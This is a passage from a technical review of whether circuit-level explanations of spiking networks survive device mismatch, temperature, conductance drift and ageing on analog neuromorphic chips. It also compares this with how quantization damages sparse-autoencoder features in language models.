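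An evolutionary search then adjusted 26 weights into and out of the steering neurons and reduced the average miss to 1.0%. The search left the wiring and the integrators' update rule alone, so the general roles almost certainly did not change. But the network was scored only on how tightly the bee circled its home, so the new weights may include corrections for a weak neuron or an unequal pair. Stronger weights on the left side than on the right would therefore not show that the bee's navigation requires that difference.

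The published results do not compare chips, but the network would be well suited to testing directly whether the explanation transfers between them. The memory consists of a few digital numbers, so a researcher could swap the north and south weights just before the return flight. On any chip where the explanation holds, the bee should set off in the opposite north–south direction and travel about the expected distance.

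### Averaging over groups of neurons

On DYNAP-SE, all 256 neurons in a core share their settings, so engineers cannot calibrate single neurons this way. They usually use a group of neurons to represent each variable instead. *Brain-inspired methods for achieving robust computation in heterogeneous mixed-signal neuromorphic processing systems* (Zendrikov, Solinas and Indiveri, 2023) measured how well this works. Within a core, the paper found coefficients of variation of 8% for the refractory period, 18% for the neurons' time constant and 14 to 30% for synaptic weights. Variations in different parameters were generally uncorrelated, so a neuron with unusually strong synapses was no more likely than others to have an unusual time constant.

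They then sent the same regular train of 200 spikes per second to all 256 neurons of one core and recorded each neuron's firing rate. The average was about 50 spikes per second. They divided the neurons into groups of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, and compared the groups' average rates. They reshuffled the neurons ten times so that the result wouldn't depend on one grouping. The variation between groups fell in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of neurons in a group, as expected if the neurons' errors are independent.

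Zendrikov and colleagues estimate that 8 or 16 neurons, read out over 100 to 200 milliseconds, give a precision equivalent to 8 bits. Two groups with the same input may still differ by more than one part in 256, the resolution 8 bits would normally give. If single neurons vary by 20%, groups of 16 still vary by 5% under the 1/√N rule.

Averaging helps an explanation transfer only if it describes a group of neurons rather than individual ones. When Zendrikov and colleagues drove 16 neurons with inputs of increasing frequency, the neurons' responses differed widely, but their average rose almost in a straight line. The claim that this group's rate follows the input should therefore transfer to another chip, but a claim about which neuron responds most strongly probably will not.

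Using ten neurons per variable to protect against mismatch means that the 1,024 neurons of a DYNAP-SE chip can represent only about 100 variables. Engineers can instead make neurons more alike by raising their bias currents, but Mendolia and colleagues found that this reduces energy efficiency.

### Errors that do not average out

All the groups in this measurement came from one core, whose neurons share the same bias circuits. The 1/√N result therefore does not cover errors that shift a whole core or chip, which matter most when moving an explanation to another chip.

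Even a weak correlation between the neurons' errors limits what averaging can do. If each neuron varies by σ and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the group's average varies by

σ_group = σ √((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

With σ at 20% and no correlation, averaging ten neurons reduces the variation to 6.3%. With a correlation of 0.1, averaging a hundred neurons reduces it only to 6.6%, and adding more neurons cannot reduce it below 6.3%.

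Correlations can also arise from the network's own activity. Zendrikov and colleagues gave a group of 16 neurons an irregular input and added excitatory connections between them. This raised the group's firing rate well above its previous maximum of about 40 spikes per second, but the group stayed active after the input stopped. Its firing also became much more regular, with the coefficient of variation of the intervals between spikes falling to 0.1, compared with 1 for the input. Adding inhibitory neurons raised it to 0.37. Zendrikov and colleagues take the low value as a sign that the neurons were firing together. This evidence is indirect, because the coefficient measures how regular the spikes are, not how often they coincide.

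Neurons that fire together share fluctuations, so adding more of them removes little of the fluctuation. *Constraints on the design of neuromorphic circuits* describes the worst case, in which neurons that prefer the same stimulus also share their random fluctuations, so no later stage can distinguish a chance increase in their firing from a stronger stimulus. Mismatch within a group can help, because differences between neurons make a shared fluctuation less likely to resemble a real signal. *Robust compression and detection of epileptiform patterns in ECoG* deliberately relies on this mismatch when using DYNAP-SE to look for signs of epilepsy in brain recordings.

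Some mechanisms correct errors as they run, so they depend less on precise averages. Schmidt and colleagues ran a chain of 190 groups, each with 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons, across a BrainScaleS-1 wafer. A tightly timed burst of spikes in one group sets off a burst in the next. In a shorter chain, strong but badly timed bursts became tighter at each step, while weak and badly timed ones died out. The groups on the wafer still responded somewhat differently, but the burst stayed compact to the end of the 190-group chain. The explanation that each group tightens the timing of its input probably holds on other wafers too, though the weakest burst that gets through may well differ.

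Zendrikov and colleagues built another such mechanism on DYNAP-SE. The network is a row of 16 groups, each with eight excitatory neurons. Neighbouring groups excite each other, and all share 20 inhibitory neurons. When two places in the row received inputs peaking at 100 and 70 spikes per second, activity settled around the stronger input and nearly disappeared at the weaker. Activity also peaked in the right place when 30% of the inputs were missing.

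The same network was a poor memory. In theory, the peak should stay in place when the input ends, so that its position stores the last value. On the chip, it began to drift between positions where it was temporarily stable. In a network of identical neurons, every position would be equally stable, and nothing in the design pulls a slightly displaced peak back to its old position. Small differences between groups can therefore determine where the peak settles, even though they hardly matter when the network chooses the stronger input. If they do, the favoured positions will differ from chip to chip, and an explanation of the network as a memory will fail to some extent on each of them.

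### Training one network for every chip

Büchel, Zendrikov and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised training of spiking neural networks for robust deployment*, propose training a network to tolerate the differences between chips rather than correcting them. They first train an ordinary, non-spiking network in software. A larger network of spiking neurons then learns to reproduce the first network's internal variables as well as its output. Each variable corresponds to a weighted sum of the activity of many spiking neurons. During training, a correction signal keeps the spiking network close to the first one, and the signal fades so that the spiking network doesn't come to depend on it. Fast connections between the neurons, set before training, also correct errors as they arise.

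To test the method, they measured mismatch on a DYNAP-SE core and simulated it at levels of 5, 10 and 20%. They trained ten networks with each of four methods and applied ten random mismatch patterns to each network at each level. The table shows the output's mean squared error.

| Training method | 10% mismatch | 20% mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Büchel and colleagues | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| Direct training with approximate gradients | 0.31 | 0.57 |
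| FORCE, which also copies a non-spiking network | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Random network with a trained readout | 6.2 | 10.5 |

The comparison is slightly uneven because the target was the non-spiking network for two of the methods and the correct answers for the other two. But FORCE had the same target as the new method, and its error was still about 19 times as large at 10% mismatch. The new method's error did grow with mismatch, from 0.009 with none to about five times that at 20%.

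These results are good evidence that behaviour can carry over without calibration or retraining, at least in simulation, but they are less informative about the mechanism. In another test, Büchel and colleagues suddenly silenced 40% of the neurons, and the network compensated well. This is excellent for reliability but makes it hard to find out what a neuron does. The usual test is to silence one neuron, which will change almost nothing here because the others make up for it, so the test would suggest that no single neuron matters. Mismatch could redistribute the work in the same way. A neuron with an unusually low threshold on a given chip may fire early and leave less for its neighbours to do.

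An explanation in terms of the non-spiking network's variables is more likely to transfer between chips, since training determines the weighted sums that represent them. A researcher could test this by raising or lowering a whole weighted sum on several chips. However, the published errors cover only the output, and two chips could produce the same output with somewhat different internal variables. Büchel and colleagues suggest that a recurrent network like theirs may be harder to interpret than a deep network that works through a task layer by layer.

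### Training with a controller

A newer method learns separately on each chip. In Saponati, De Luca and colleagues (2025), in *A feedback control optimizer for online and hardware-aware training*, every output neuron has a target firing rate for each class of input and two control neurons. One control neuron excites the output neuron when it fires below its target, and the other inhibits it when it fires above. The same feedback also changes the weights. Whenever an input spike arrives, its weight changes by

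Δw = η I_fb

where η is the learning rate and I_fb the current feedback. As the weights improve, the output neuron needs less help to reach its target, and after training the control neurons switch off.

Saponati and colleagues simulated this with mismatch of up to 20% in the parameters of the output and control neurons. The task was to tell which of three regions of a yin-yang symbol a point belongs to. Accuracy was stable up to 10% mismatch and fell clearly beyond that. Using two neurons for each unit restored it, even at 20%. Averaging over two neurons reduces a 20% spread only to 14%, so learning probably accounts for much of the recovery. Accuracy had limited room to fall, though, because the network reached 63% without mismatch, about as well as an ordinary single-layer network can do.

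Haag and colleagues then ran the method on a real DYNAP-SE chip and reached 67%. They combined it with the other remedies, using ten neurons for each unit and calibrating the input spikes and the controller before training so that the feedback was proportional to the error. They also measured how firing rates changed with synaptic strength to choose a range of weights.

This kind of training sets a target rate for every unit, so it preserves each unit's role as well as the final answer. On any chip where it succeeds, the unit for a given region fires fastest when the point lies there, whatever the weights are. This works because the network, like the Pong network, has no hidden neurons, whose roles the training would not determine.

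## Temperature, drift and ageing on a single chip

Calibration and training fit a chip as it is on one day. If a researcher explains a network that day and tests the explanation on the same chip a year later, the chip serves as chip A in the transfer test on the first date and as chip B on the second. This is an easier case than moving to another copy, because every neuron is in the same place and keeps most of its manufacturing variations. But the currents and conductances change even when the stored settings stay the same.

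The devices on a single chip change for three main reasons. Their temperature changes within seconds when the chip warms up under load, and over months with the seasons. Stored conductances drift for seconds to years after programming, and transistors wear over months and years of use. The effects of temperature largely reverse when the chip cools, so an explanation that fails while the chip is hot may hold again afterwards. Drift continues until someone rewrites the memory, and wear reverses only in part.

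### Heat changes some circuits more than others

*Mitigating Imperfections in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Circuits* (2021) ranks temperature as the most drastic influence on such circuits. In the equation for a transistor below threshold, the thermal voltage U_T rises in proportion to absolute temperature, and the threshold voltage V_th falls by about 1 mV per degree. Ten degrees of warming raise the current by about 54% if the gate voltage is 200 mV below threshold, and by about 41% if it is 100 mV below. Weak currents therefore grow by a larger factor than strong ones, even without mismatch.

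Some circuits keep their mechanism even when their firing rates change greatly. Mendolia and colleagues warmed their test chip from 5 to 45 °C while holding the gate voltages constant. One neuron's spikes and another's bursts rose from roughly 0.5 to 25 per second, but each neuron kept its type of firing. The currents in the feedback loops all grew by a similar factor, so the tipping points stayed in the same order.

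The bursts shrank from four spikes to two because the slowest feedback loop, which ends a burst, sped up and nothing offset the change. An explanation of how the loops produce a burst would hold at both temperatures, even though the number of spikes in each burst differs.

Stored weights are less well behaved. Rizzo, Strangio and colleagues (2024), in *Temperature-Resilient Analog Neuromorphic Chip in Single-Polysilicon CMOS Technology*, measured a small network that stores its weights on floating gates and recognises digits in images of 4 × 4 pixels. Thirty degrees of warming could change a weight by more than 75%. They separate three effects:

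- Magnification multiplies all weights by roughly the same factor.
- Bending makes weak weights grow by more than strong ones. Between 30 and 60 °C, it reduces a ratio of 10 to 1 between two weights to about 8 to 1.
- Spread makes two cells with the same programmed weight respond differently to heat, because of mismatch.

Magnification alone would not change this network's answers, because it multiplies all of a layer's outputs by the same factor, so the largest stays the largest. In practice, the amplifiers reach the limit of their supply voltage when the chip is hot, and the signals shrink towards the noise when it is cold. Bending changes the weights' relative sizes but not their order. Spread can also change their order, so it is the most serious of the three for an explanation of which input matters most.

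At 30 °C the chip classified 83% of the images correctly. Without compensation, accuracy fell to 77.7% at 10 °C and 70.9% at 60 °C. At 10 °C the chip mainly mistook 2s for 3s, while at 60 °C it made errors with every digit. Lowering the weights' read voltage by 3 mV per degree of warming kept accuracy above 81.5% over the whole range. This adjustment counters magnification and bending but cannot remove the spread, because all the cells share a single voltage.

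In *Beyond Noise* (2026), Summ, Wang and colleagues measured such differences neuron by neuron on one BrainScaleS-2 chip. They heated the chip from 40 to 90 °C with a heat gun in six minutes, let it cool for ten, and compared its matrix multiplications with exact results throughout. For each multiplication, they estimated the chip's overall gain as the median ratio of measured to exact output. They then scaled the exact results by this gain and calculated each neuron's remaining error.

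Heating lowered the gain, but it also shifted the neurons' average errors by different amounts and in different directions. Most of the neurons that Summ and colleagues plot became less accurate, while one that had been far off at 40 °C partly recovered. These shifts remained after they had allowed for the overall gain, so no single correction factor could undo them. Random noise also grew relative to the signal, but it accounted for only a small part of the loss of accuracy.

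As with calibration errors, neurons that balance positive against negative inputs are most at risk. But the shifts follow temperature very predictably, so a researcher could measure them once for each neuron and correct for them afterwards, though they would have to repeat the measurements on every chip.

### Using populations to resist temperature

Averaging over a group of neurons helps less against temperature than against mismatch, because heat affects the whole group at once. Kauderer-Abrams, Gilbert and colleagues could read the temperature to within 0.07 °C from the activity of 400 silicon neurons (*A Population-Level Approach to Temperature Robustness in Neuromorphic Systems*, 2017). Anyone who interprets that activity as representing another variable therefore has to account for temperature too.

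They used such populations to compute a wave-like function as a weighted sum of the neurons' responses, with weights chosen to work across a range of temperatures. Over a range of only 2 °C, they needed 560 neurons to match the precision of 35 neurons at a single temperature. Sixteen times as many neurons would normally cut the error to a quarter if the neurons' errors were independent, but here the extra neurons only made up for the 2 °C of variation.

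In *PinT*, Reid, Montoya and Boahen let the weights in the sum change with temperature instead. They tested this across a 38 °C range with populations of 64 to 1,936 neurons on Braindrop, another mixed-signal chip. Weights that changed linearly with temperature reduced the error slightly in an analysis of recorded responses, but performed about as well as fixed weights when run on the chip.

Fixed weights make explanations easier, because each neuron's response has the same weight in the result at every temperature. If the weights change with temperature, a claim about how much a neuron contributes has to include the temperature. In another version of the method, Reid and colleagues could switch off up to 90% of the neurons without increasing the error. Because most individual neurons in such a population are dispensable, explanations of it should refer to the weighted sum.

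### How conductances drift

The glassy part of a phase-change cell continues to settle after programming, which lowers the cell's conductance. The usual drift law is

G(t) = G(t₀) (t/t₀)^(−v)

where G(t₀) is the conductance at a reference time t₀ after programming and v is the drift exponent. A larger v means faster drift. According to *Analog Alchemy* (2024), the law describes drift well from microseconds to hours, so applying it to a whole year is an extrapolation.

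From one minute to one day, t/t₀ is 1,440. With v = 0.05, the cell keeps 1,440^(−0.05), or about 70%, of its conductance. Two weights that start equal but have exponents of 0.03 and 0.07 fall to about 80% and 60% of their initial value by the end of the day. The table gives conductance relative to its value at one minute.

| Time since programming | v = 0.03 | v = 0.05 | v = 0.07 | Weight with v = 0.07 relative to weight with v = 0.03 |
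|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 88% | 81% | 75% | 85% |
| One day | 80% | 70% | 60% | 75% |
| One year | 67% | 52% | 40% | 59% |

The ratio between the two weights drifts more in the first day after programming than in the rest of the year, so a researcher who waits a day before analysing the chip will study a more stable network.

After a day, a gain factor of about 1.42 restores the two weights' original average but leaves one weight 14% too strong and the other 14% too weak. No common factor can make them equal again.

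Whether drift matters depends on the explanation. Suppose the neuron with two inputs of weight 0.7 stores its weights in phase-change cells, while its threshold stays fixed at 1. If both weights drift with exponent v = 0.05, they fall to 0.49 within a day and the neuron stops firing, because their sum is now below the threshold. Multiplying both weights by one gain factor fully corrects this. If the exponents are instead 0.03 and 0.07, the same correction gives weights of 0.80 and 0.60. The explanation that the neuron fires only when both inputs are active still holds, but the claim that both inputs count equally does not.

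Spread in v can also reverse the order of two weights. A weight of 1.0 with v = 0.07 and one of 0.8 with v = 0.03 become equal after about four and a half hours. After a day they are 0.60 and 0.64, so the input that used to be weaker has more influence. A gain factor multiplies both weights equally, so it does not restore their original order.

Even identical cells can drift apart if they were programmed at different times. *Analog Alchemy* notes that drift restarts whenever a programming pulse partly recrystallises the cell. If one cell with v = 0.05 was programmed a day ago and an identical cell was restored to the same starting value an hour ago, the first is now at 70% of that value and the second at 81%. A chip that updates only some of its weights will therefore contain many such differences.

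Engineers have greatly reduced drift in recent devices. The average drift exponent was about 0.06 in the chip described in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019). In *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026), Syed, Coccia and colleagues placed a thin carbon film alongside the phase-change material so that much of the current bypasses the glassy region. The median exponent in one version of this device was 0.006. With that exponent, a cell would lose about 4% of its conductance between the first minute and the end of the first day, and about 8% by the end of the first year.

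The film also makes the cells less sensitive to heat. Between 25 and 55 °C, the conductance of the glassy material alone would rise about 2.8-fold, judging from the activation energy Syed and colleagues measured. The film's conductance would rise about 1.4-fold, and their finished devices behaved more like the film.

Memristors drift differently. *High-accuracy inference using HfOxSy/HfS2 Memristors* (2025) reports less than 3% drift in its own devices, compared with up to 30% over the same period in a model based on thousands of hafnium oxide memristors. *VeRA+* (2026) uses a model in which the average change in conductance and the spread both grow with the logarithm of time and are similar in size after a day. In this model, the average change is an increase of the same size for every cell, whatever its starting value. If a chip stores each weight as the difference between two conductances,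 this increase cancels out, but the spread remains.

Floating-gate cells leak charge. In *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues (2026) programmed cells to currents between 0.4 and 80 nA and measured them again after 10, 30 and 60 days at room temperature. The charge loss raised the currents, and cells with a larger average loss also differed more from one another.

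### Wear in the transistors

Transistors age even if the stored weights are stable. In bias temperature instability, a voltage on the gate gradually creates or fills defects in and around the insulating layer beneath it, which shifts the transistor's threshold voltage. Heat speeds this up, and part of the shift disappears when the voltage is removed. Hot-carrier damage occurs when a strong electric field gives electrons or holes enough energy to damage the insulator or become trapped in it. Floating-gate memories deliberately use this kind of high-energy injection. Brazzini and colleagues programmed their cells by driving energetic electrons into the gate with 4.6 V pulses and read them at 1 V.

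Bias temperature instability often grows roughly as the sixth root of time. A threshold shift of 5 mV after one month would then become about 10 mV after five years. In a transistor operating below threshold with a fixed gate voltage, those shifts would lower the current by about 13% and 24%. Reliability engineers often treat a shift of about 50 mV as the end of a transistor's life. A digital gate may still work at that point, but the current in an analog transistor operating below threshold would have fallen almost fourfold.

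Circuits that run below threshold should age much more slowly than these limits suggest, because their voltages and currents are low. Analog circuits that use higher voltages or run hot are at greater risk. Long-term measurements of complete neuromorphic networks are scarce, so it is uncertain how much ageing affects their mechanisms.

Wear also depends on use. Two transistors that matched when new can become mismatched if one spends more time with a high voltage on its gate. A more active neuron could therefore age differently from a less active one, and the network's own activity would gradually alter the differences between its neurons. Averaging over a group of neurons would not remove this change if they were all equally active.

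### Correcting drift without relearning

*Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023) describes the simplest correction for drift, which restores the overall gain. Immediately after programming, the chip processes a set of known test inputs, and software adds up the sizes of all the outputs. Before later use, the chip processes the same inputs again, and the software multiplies all subsequent outputs by the ratio of the original sum to the new one.

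*Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* tested this kind of correction with 361,722 measured weights. Without it, accuracy on an image-recognition task fell from 93.75% to 10%, no better than guessing, within about 1,000 seconds. At the average drift exponent, the weights had shrunk by only about 20% by then since the first measurement at 25 seconds, but such losses build up across the network's more than thirty layers. Applying one gain factor per layer kept accuracy above 92.6% for a day.

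However, the original relative weights did not return. On a later phase-change chip, Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues found that weight errors kept growing even after each core received its own gain correction (*A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, 2022). Each weight drifts at a slightly different rate, which depends on the device and its conductance.

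Software can also correct each neuron separately. Many networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts a stored average from a neuron's input and divides the result by a stored measure of its usual variation. As the weights drift, these stored numbers become outdated, but the software can recompute them from sample inputs. In simulations of a phase-change network, *Hybrid In-memory Computing Architecture for the Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that accuracy without correction fell little in about the first 12 days but severely after that. Recomputing the numbers with about 5% of the training images kept accuracy close to its original level for over a year.

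Brazzini and colleagues simulated both kinds of correction using their measurements of leaking floating gates. They adjusted the read voltage to offset the average loss and recomputed the normalisation to deal with the variation between cells. The table shows accuracy on two image-recognition tasks.

| Time since programming | First network, normalisation only | First network, both corrections | Second network, normalisation only | Second network, both corrections |
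|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any loss | 93.7% | 93.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| 10 days | 91.3% | 92.5% | 77.4% | 80.3% |
| 30 days | 86.9% | 92.2% | 70.8% | 79.6% |
| 60 days | 59.6% | 91.4% | 45.9% | 78.3% |

With both corrections, the networks lost only 2 to 4 points of accuracy in two months, although neither correction restores individual weights. If two equally strong inputs to a neuron drift to 80% and 60% of their original strength, normalisation returns the neuron's total input to its usual range, but the first input still counts a third more than the second. The high accuracy shows that the networks tolerate such errors, but some neurons may now respond to different features.

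Rewriting the weights better preserves an explanation because it returns each weight to its original target, within the precision of programming. Rizzo and colleagues' network lost about 3 points of accuracy in a week, and they propose refreshing the memory weekly to recover it. Rewriting does not repair worn transistors outside the memory, which engineers must calibrate again, as they did when the chip was new.

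Recalibration works best at the chip's operating temperature. Summ and colleagues calibrated BrainScaleS-2 at 40, 60 and 80 °C and tested a speech-recognition network between 40 and 90 °C. When trained in software, the network was most accurate near the calibration temperature. But training with the chip in the loop always took place at 40 °C, so networks using the 60 or 80 °C calibration learned to compensate for that calibration's errors at 40 °C. They tended to do well below the calibration temperature and deteriorated rapidly above it. Such networks therefore partly learn a correction for one combination of calibration and temperature, which a later recalibration can make obsolete.

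### When the chip keeps learning

A chip can also correct itself as it runs. *Neuromorphic electronic circuits for building autonomous cognitive systems* suggests using homeostatic synaptic scaling to compensate for changes in temperature. A circuit monitors a neuron's activity and strengthens or weakens all its synapses together to keep that activity in a normal range. Because the synapses all change by the same factor, their relative weights stay the same, so an explanation in terms of relative weights should still hold, as it does after a gain correction.

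Learning from errors is less predictable, because it can change each weight separately. Suppose an output neuron has a threshold of 1 and receives input from neuron P with weight 1.1 and from neuron Q with weight 0.3. In normal use, P and Q are always active together. P alone can make the output neuron fire, and it still fires when Q is silenced, so a researcher correctly concludes that P controls the output.

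After a day of drift, with v = 0.07 for P's weight and 0.03 for Q's, the weights are 0.66 and 0.24. They add up to 0.90, and the output no longer fires. The network can recover in several ways.

| Method of recovery | Weight from P | Weight from Q | Output when Q is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the original weights | 1.10 | 0.30 | Fires |
| One gain factor | 1.03 | 0.37 | Fires |
| Learning that adds the same amount to both active synapses | 0.91 | 0.49 | Does not fire |

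All three methods restore the total to 1.4, and therefore restore the same behaviour in normal use. After learning, however, the output needs both P and Q, so the old explanation is false. If the chip learns a little every few minutes, its accuracy may never dip, and no one could tell from the accuracy record when the mechanism changed.

How often this happens on real chips is unknown, but a single neuron can perform the same task in more than one way. *Spatiotemporal Pattern Recognition in Single Mixed-Signal VLSI Neurons with Heterogeneous Dynamic Synapses* describes a DYNAP-SE neuron that at first could not tell two spike patterns apart. The researchers randomly reassigned its inputs to other synapse circuits 200 times, and four of these arrangements made the neuron fire for one pattern and not for the other. The paper lists two of the four in full, and they use almost entirely different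 circuits. If a learning rule were judged only by the neuron's response, either arrangement would be equally acceptable.

The same researchers chose to reassign digital addresses partly because these changes are easy to observe and reproduce. They say the state of volatile learning synapses is harder to read and restore. If a chip learns continuously in such synapses, a researcher may be unable to return it to the state in which an explanation held.

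Learning is safer when the task fixes each neuron's role, as in the Pong network. A designer could protect hidden neurons by training them towards recorded responses, as Afroz and colleagues did between chips, but this would limit how freely the network could adapt.

Hardware changes can also alter how a network responds to unusual inputs without much effect on its accuracy. In *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks*, Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack that reconstructs typical inputs from a trained network. At comparable accuracy, changes to the neurons' thresholds made the reconstructed images up to 51.8% more similar to real ones. The study concerns privacy and does not identify the networks' mechanisms.

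A chip that still behaves normally when heated may have changed inside, even though two circuits that agree at one temperature can differ at another. In a rhythm-generating circuit in crabs, similar rhythms can likewise come from different combinations of synaptic and cellular properties, which could make individual animals react differently to warming. Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012) studied this circuit in *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes* and found that the order and relative timing of the neurons' activity were robust to warming.

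## Simulations and direct tests of whether explanations survive altered hardware

Neuroscientists can find the same identified neurons in many crabs and check whether they play the same roles in each animal. No published study appears to have done the same for analog chips by working out a circuit-level explanation on one chip and testing it on another. Raghav and colleagues compared individual hidden neurons across five chips but did not force any of them on or off. Wunderlich and colleagues moved learning settings among three chips but measured only the reward.

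The other relevant evidence comes from software. Some researchers have developed interpretability methods for spiking networks. Others have changed a network's weights or simulated its hardware, then checked whether a property other than accuracy stayed the same.

### Interpretability methods for spiking networks

*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) explains a spiking network in terms of groups of neurons that fire together. The network sorts small photographs into 100 classes with 72% accuracy. The team ran 10,000 test images through it for four time steps each, which gave every neuron a record of 40,000 steps. For each neuron, they looked for neurons in the previous layer that fired at the same steps more often than expected by chance. In the layers they report, between 7 and 14% of pairs passed this test.

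A typical neuron stayed almost silent until enough of its group fired together, after which its chance of firing rose roughly linearly. The groups carried reliable information about an image's class only in the rare moments when many members fired at once. Adding noise to the images disrupted this pattern, mostly in the early and middle layers. Shuffling the weights broke up the groups, which suggests that learning had created them.

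Such an explanation might tolerate mismatch fairly well. In earlier work on the visual cortex of mice, the team found that a neuron's response depended on how many members of its group were active, regardless of which ones. If the same is true on a chip, a few unusually weak members would make little difference.

The team identified the groups using normal images and kept the same neurons in each group when they added noise. To test directly whether an explanation transfers, a researcher could identify the groups on chip A and measure the same neurons' response curves on chip B. However, the groups are based on correlations, and the team left causal tests to future work. They also worked entirely in software, without mismatch.

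An older method, Spike Activation Maps, uses the intervals between a neuron's spikes to estimate how much the neuron matters for a given image. If mismatch gives one of two neurons a lower threshold, that neuron will fire at shorter intervals for the same input and look more important, even if both contribute equally to the decision.

Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, use logic instead of statistics to explain a spiking network's answers. They model a simplified network as a causal model in which every variable is 0 or 1. A solver searches for a set of pixels that guarantees the network's answer whatever the other pixels are. On handwritten digits, these explanations never contained completely irrelevant pixels. SHAP, a popular attribution method, cannot guarantee this.

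The guarantee holds for the model but may not hold for an analog copy of the network. Suppose a neuron in the model fires when at least three of its inputs are active, each with weight 1. In hardware, its threshold is set to 2.5, which leaves a margin of half an input on either side. If the weights and the threshold vary independently by 10%, the neuron will fail to fire with three active inputs on about 5% of chips. A proof that relies on a hundred such neurons would contain a false step on nearly every chip, although its conclusion might still be true.

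### Rounding the weights of a language model

There is more evidence from digital networks, because engineers routinely quantize them, rounding their weights to fewer bits to save memory. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tested whether the features researchers use to interpret a language model survive quantization.

The features came from sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity down into thousands of components, each active on only a few inputs and often easy to interpret. Duan applied autoencoders trained on the original versions of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, to the rounded versions without changing them. This is like moving an explanation to another chip while keeping the same matching of parts to roles. Duan ran the same text through both versions and counted a feature as surviving if the correlation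 between its activity in the two was above 0.9.

In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The second column gives a rough estimate of the rounding error, assuming that each group of weights follows a bell curve and that its largest weight is about 3.5 times the typical one.

| Bits per weight | Rounding error relative to a typical weight | Change in Gemma's perplexity | Gemma features surviving | Pythia features surviving |
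|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | +2.6% | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| 7 | 1.6% | −5.6% | 81.3% | 86.3% |
| 6 | 3% | +4.0% | 51.3% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 7% | +17.7% | 27.7% | 38.0% |
| 4 | 14% | +46.1% | 12.4% | 14.5% |

At 7 bits, Gemma predicted text slightly better than the original model, but almost a fifth of its features did not survive. At 6 bits, about half were lost, although a second perplexity measure still showed a small improvement. Most of the lost features were blurred rather than gone. None of Gemma's correlations fell below 0.5 at 6 bits, but more than half did at 4 bits. The surviving features were not perfect copies either, since a correlation of 0.9 allows random error almost half as large as the feature's own variation.

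The 14 to 30% variation in DYNAP-SE's synaptic weights is at least as large as the estimated rounding error at 4 bits. This suggests that few of a language model's features would still be recognisable if someone copied its weights onto hardware with that much mismatch without correcting for it. The comparison is rough, because rounding affects small weights proportionally more than large ones, while mismatch changes all weights by similar percentages. Engineers would also normally calibrate or retrain the network, which could preserve some features and alter others.

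Duan could predict fairly accurately which features would survive. At 6 bits, 5% of the quarter of Gemma's features with the weakest peak activity survived, compared with 92% of the quarter with the strongest. Duan also pruned the models by setting the smallest 16 to 18% of the weights to zero, which raised perplexity about as much as rounding did. Pruning and rounding damaged largely the same features. If mismatch also damages those features, a researcher could use the software network to predict which parts of an explanation are likely to fail on a chip, much as Raghav and colleagues could predict which neurons would make errors.

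These correlations do not show whether the surviving features still have the same function. Duan cites earlier pruning work that found that a feature's survival does not necessarily predict how much the network depends on it. A fixed autoencoder also cannot distinguish a feature that has disappeared from one that a slightly different combination of neurons now represents.

Rounding differs from device mismatch mainly in that it follows a fixed rule, so every copy of a 6-bit model contains the same errors. A researcher can therefore analyse the rounded model once and apply the results to all copies. Each analog chip, however, has its own errors. Suppose half of a network's features survive on each of two chips. If the losses are independent, a quarter of the features will survive on both chips, but if both chips lose the same fragile features, half will. Studies of rounding cannot show which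 of these happens.

Research on how rounding changes mechanisms is also at an early stage. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes it as fragmented, with each study examining an isolated behaviour. Some studies examine damage to the mechanism a model uses to refuse requests, and others examine the accidental return of knowledge that developers had made a model unlearn. Neither kind of study varies the errors from one copy of a model to another.

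### Changes that accuracy does not reveal

Sorrentino and colleagues added random errors when they simulated their privacy attack on a memristor chip. The attack reconstructs images by searching for typical inputs. Interpretability researchers use similar searches to visualise what part of a network responds to, so the reconstructed images give a crude picture of what the network treats as typical of a class.

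The study used the same trained weights in software and in a simulated chip, where conductances varied by about 10% between devices and fluctuated from one operation to the next. Moving the weights to the simulated chip made little difference. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 96.3% to 95.9%, and for one representative digit, the similarity between the reconstructed image and a real one fell from 0.368 to 0.360, where 1 means identical.

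Larger changes appeared when they added further faults. The table shows the average similarity across digits.

| Added fault | Accuracy | Similarity to real images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 0.328 |
| Conductance drift | 95.6% | 0.351 |
| Weight noise | 78.9% | 0.211 |
| Shifted neuron thresholds | 70.2% | 0.498 |
| Deleted spikes | 70.2% | 0.328 |

Shifting the thresholds and deleting spikes reduced accuracy by the same amount, but only the threshold shift changed the similarity. Accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of what this kind of search will find. It is less clear whether the mechanism changed. The weights stayed the same throughout, and the shifted thresholds may only have made the search easier by changing how readily the neurons fired.

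The simulation also simplifies real hardware. Simulations of mismatch usually draw each device's error independently from a bell curve, which leaves out the errors that neurons on a real chip share. The search averages over many simulated hardware states, so its images describe a typical device instead of a particular one. Sorrentino and colleagues note that measuring how privacy varies between devices would require physical chips.

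Fairness is another property that could change while accuracy stays the same. *Benchmarking Fairness in Spiking Neural Networks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 spiking networks on photographs of faces. According to the abstract, hardware limits such as reduced spike precision widened accuracy gaps between demographic groups by up to 41%. However, the detailed results come from ordinary graphics processors and include no comparison between hardware platforms, so the 41% figure has little support. The simulators named in the abstract are for Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker, which are digital chips without analog mismatch.

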